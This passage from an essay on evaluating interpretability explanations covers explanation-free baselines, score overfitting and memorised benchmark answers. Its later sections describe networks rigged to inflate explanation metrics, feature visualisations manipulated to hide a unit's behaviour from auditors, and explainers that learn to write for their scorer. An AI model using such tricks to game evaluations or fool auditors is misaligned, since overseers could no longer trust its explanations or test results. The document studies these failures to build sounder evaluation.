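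The position cue's effect on rankings is less clear. Jev's scores for 49 features on the two sets of passages had a Spearman correlation of 0.732, and a test Chen had specified in advance did not show that the cue had reordered the features. But the test may be weak. When Chen planted an artificial cue in half of the features, the test detected harm in none of 200 trials. The planted cue had raised the scores without changing the order much, so it is still unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

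Chen also checked one published comparison, in which an SAE with 131,000 features had a median fuzzing score 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. The count rule did 0.028 worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that relied on counting would have narrowed the published gap. Llama did not reproduce that gap. It gave the larger SAE a slightly lower score, by an amount that chance could explain, and matching the marks changed the difference by only 0.004. These results give little reason to discard published rankings, but they don't confirm them.

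### Baselines that ignore the explanation

Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best score that any explanation-free rule gets on the same items. A score would count as evidence about the explanation only if it met two conditions:

score with the real explanation > best explanation-free score

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ best explanation-free score

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, at 0.838 against 0.969 or more. On the 64-token passages cut at random, the position rules score close to 0. On the same passages, Jev scores 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each explanation belongs to a different feature. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, scores 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

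The first condition can reject a scorer that uses the explanation. On Neuronpedia's own passages, Jev scored 0.478, well below the ninth-token rule's 0.732, yet shuffling the explanations removed about 94 per cent of Jev's score. The shuffled control is better evidence of whether a scorer uses the explanation, while the explanation-free baseline is more useful for judging whether the size of the score is meaningful. The baseline's result also depends on which rules researchers think of, so they should choose the rules before they see the scores.

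A shuffled explanation is usually easy to reject. For the place-name feature, "proper nouns" would score far higher than an unrelated description and still be too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses harder negatives, passages where the feature doesn't fire but a feature with a similar direction does. These can expose an overly broad explanation. The paper also takes its test passages from different articles than those given to the explainer, and has two models test each other's descriptions.

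### Fitting a score to one set of labels

Even with clean items, researchers can raise a score's agreement with human ratings by trying many versions of the score. Suppose a researcher has 40 explanations with human ratings and tries 20 versions, combining five prompts, two thresholds and two metrics. Suppose also that each version's true correlation with the ratings is 0.50. The measured correlations will vary by chance, some above 0.50 and some below, and the researcher reports the highest.

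On the z scale used earlier for confidence intervals, a correlation of 0.50 is 0.549, and the standard error with 40 explanations is 1 ÷ √37, or 0.164. The largest of 20 independent random errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The expected z for the best version is therefore 0.549 + 1.87 × 0.164 = 0.856, which converts back to a correlation of 0.69. Real versions share the same explanations and ratings, so their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller.

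| Rated explanations | True correlation | Best of 20, independent errors | Best of 20, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

On newly rated explanations, the winning version would fall back to about 0.50. Many human studies in this field have fewer than 100 items, so a modest search over prompts could produce much of the difference between a mediocre correlation and a good one. Researchers rarely report how many versions they tried.

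Gulko and colleagues tuned and tested CE-Bench on the same SAEs. Zimmermann and colleagues lowered the risk of overfitting by fitting only one parameter and checking their score against answers from new participants.

New labels are expensive, so a cheaper safeguard is to hold back some of the existing ones. Researchers can choose the prompt, threshold and metric on one set of units and report agreement on another. This works only if they use the second set once, because reusing it makes it another tuning set.

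Preregistration, in which researchers write down a test and how they will read its result before running it, limits the search even without new labels. Chen's paper preregisters most of its comparisons and marks the analyses chosen afterwards. One of these is the rule that compares each passage with the run's largest number of marks. It scored 0.905 on the data that had suggested it and 0.902 on new features. The second test was needed to show that choosing the rule after the fact had inflated the result very little in this case.

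### Answers that the model has already seen

A reference set can also lose its value when its answers enter a model's training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the parts of a circuit and describes what each part does. The agent appeared competitive when they compared its descriptions with experts' published analyses of six circuits, including the one for the sentences about Mary and John.

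They then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results. It listed attention heads by layer and number, with the role the original researchers had given each one. Little had suggested that Claude knew the circuit, since it had not mentioned recognising the task, had mostly used its own wording, and had still got some components wrong. GPT-5, which judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

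To measure how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until scrambled results made up more than about 70 per cent of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the fall, because an agent that recited the published answer would have been unaffected. The steady accuracy before the fall could mean either that the agent remembered the answer or that it could still detect the real pattern in the mixture.

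A model can also score well by guessing. For another circuit, which tracks what is in which box, Claude proposed a procedure close to the published one without running any experiments. Few circuits have published analyses, and the parts of those circuits tend to do similar things, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

To match published answers, an agent must also reproduce their mistakes. Experts had described one attention head in the model Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this description on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that described the head more accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

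*ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, checks for leaked answers by having the agents guess without running code. They got fewer than 9 per cent of the answers right. Like a rule that ignores the explanation, this baseline shows how much of a score can be achieved without the work that the test is supposed to measure. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes questions that nobody has specifically studied, so there is no published answer to remember.

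*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainers on existing public descriptions of SAE features and tests them on 1,550 held-out features. A language model judges how close each new description is to the existing one, which the paper calls "gold". Holding features out prevents an explainer from repeating a memorised description, but it can still learn patterns shared by the whole collection. If most of the existing descriptions are too broad, an explainer that has learned to write broad descriptions will match the held-out ones well. The paper also reports simulation scores, which don't directly reward this kind of imitation.

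### Explanations selected and trained on the score

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording fits automated scores better because it describes a tendency. Optimising a score can improve explanations as long as the score and the quality of the explanations keep rising together.

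Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used a simulation score as a target in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They sampled 25 descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the highest-scoring one for each. They had also trained the explainer on descriptions chosen in an earlier round of selection. Selection clearly helped for one neuron, which fires on word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". Of five candidate descriptions, the one that listed these fragments scored 0.86, and vague ones about technical terms or official documents scored under 0.05.

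On 100 random neurons, the descriptions selected by the automated method scored 0.61 on average, and those written by a human expert scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and had scored highest of four people in a trial. The expert could see each draft's score and revise it, and wrote about three drafts per neuron. Both sets of descriptions were therefore optimized for the score, and the automated method had about eight times as many attempts. The comparison shows that the method gets higher scores, but not that people would find its descriptions more useful.

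Tests by Choi and colleagues make it less likely that the automated descriptions led because of lucky selection or a biased scorer. They chose the best descriptions on one set of passages and compared them on another, so neither side benefited from luck in the selection. Separately, they found that selected descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on new passages. They had trained their scorer on machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured that style, but with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the automated descriptions still led by 0.38 to 0.34.

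Neither check involves a person reading the descriptions. For a neuron about reinforcement learning, the automated description scored 0.83 and the expert's scored 0.74. Both named the subject and gave a few example words, and a reader would learn much the same from either. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained scorer can pick up links between descriptions and activations that people can't follow. They say it may then give higher scores to less understandable descriptions, though their study doesn't show that this happened.

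A trained scorer can also learn to predict activations without the description. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages with the descriptions left blank, and it scored 83 per cent as high as the same model trained with descriptions. Transluce used different passages and a larger model, so this figure does not apply to its scorer. Shuffling the descriptions would be an easy way to test Transluce's scorer for this problem.

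He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used feature activations as the reward for training an explainer. They first trained it on Neuronpedia's explanations, treating them as correct labels. The explainer then wrote several candidate explanations for each new feature, and another model wrote texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's reward was the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer candidates with high rewards, then repeated the process with the improved explainer.

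Optimising the reward also improved the explainer's scores on two other tests. After the first round, it gained about 20 percentage points on the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and 5 points on their output test, which measures whether a description fits the feature's effects. This is some evidence against a complete collapse.

However, the reward does not penalise an explanation for being too narrow. For the invented feature, "Nairobi" would earn as much as "names of places", because one text that strongly activates the feature is enough. The input test also uses texts written from the explanation, so it would not catch the omission of Ohio and Lisbon either. The output test is less affected by this problem, and it improved least. In one of the paper's examples, a text written from the new explanation activated a programming feature at 135.5, well above the highest value in Neuronpedia's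 records, 80.6. He and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the explanation. It shows that the explanation contains strong triggers, but a sentence packed with them is weak evidence about the ordinary passages in which the feature activates.

Scores that mostly measure recall do the opposite and favour vague explanations. In an example from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the explanation "stop" scores well for a feature that fires only on phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features with automated scores above 0.9 that did not respond to any of the new texts generated to activate them, though the way the texts began may explain three of the eight cases. These examples show that broad or incomplete explanations can score well, but not that an explainer learned to write them for that reason.

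An explainer trained on recall could learn to list every category that might apply, though the evidence for this is an analogy with another task. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing criticisms that covered the points people had made. It learned to write far too many, and its benchmark performance fell. When the researchers switched to an F1-based reward, which also penalises irrelevant points, the model eventually learned to repeat the same criticism over and over.

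Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic (2026) introduced, provide more direct evidence. One model describes a target model's internal activity in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activity from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate, and training rewards such descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training made descriptions more useful but also increased unsupported statements and faults in the writing. An explainer might also learn to write for the scorer rather than for people, as happened in an artificial test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

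### Networks changed to score well

Researchers can also raise a score by changing the network. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the score for comprehensiveness, which is the drop in a model's confidence when the words highlighted by an explanation are removed. They put a second model in front of a film-review classifier to detect whether the input was a whole review, only the highlighted words, or a review with those words removed. Whole reviews went to the original classifier. When the highlighted words had been removed, the system set its confidence in the original answer to zero.

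If a model is 70 per cent confident that a review is positive, and 40 per cent confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. With the trick, the second figure falls to zero and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7. On the full set of reviews, one method's average rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the answers and highlights for whole reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without the trick. Hsia and colleagues built the system as a demonstration, so it shows that the measure can fail completely, but not that anyone has cheated this way.

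In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used a similar trick on feature visualisations, which are synthetic images generated to show what a unit detects. They added a small circuit to an image classifier. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because the synthetic ones begin as random noise. A unit for feathers responds as usual to photographs, but when the input is synthetic, the circuit replaces its response with that of a unit for doughnuts, so the visualisation of the feather unit shows a doughnut.

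They did this for the whole last layer, and could make its units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy on photographs dropped only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method needed no detector and made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical, without any loss of accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) changes a unit's visualisation through training, with an added penalty that keeps the rest of the network close to the original.

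All these methods require access to the network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a company might use them to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, but say that such cases may rarely be plausible. They also found that unaltered networks process visualisations and photographs largely along different paths, so visualisations can mislead without any manipulation.

A similarity score calculated from manipulated visualisations could be too high or too low. The main results for the Machine Interpretability Score would be almost unaffected, because they use photographs as both examples and test images. This is a practical reason to prefer real inputs when a network's developer might want a good score.

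Training a network to be interpretable would be a more ordinary way to optimise the score, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest using a future version of theirs for this. When they trained a ResNet-50 to classify images, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that units detect simple things such as colours early in training and that more complex detectors later replace them. Training a network to keep the score high might prevent that replacement.

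A language model could also become easier to explain by behaving more crudely. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training a model on how well its explanation of itself lets an outside judge predict its behaviour. It gives the example of a model that refuses a request exactly when the request contains the word "bomb". If the model stated this rule, its explanation would be accurate and the judge's predictions nearly perfect, but the model would refuse a question about the history of the atomic bomb and might answer a dangerous one that avoided the word.
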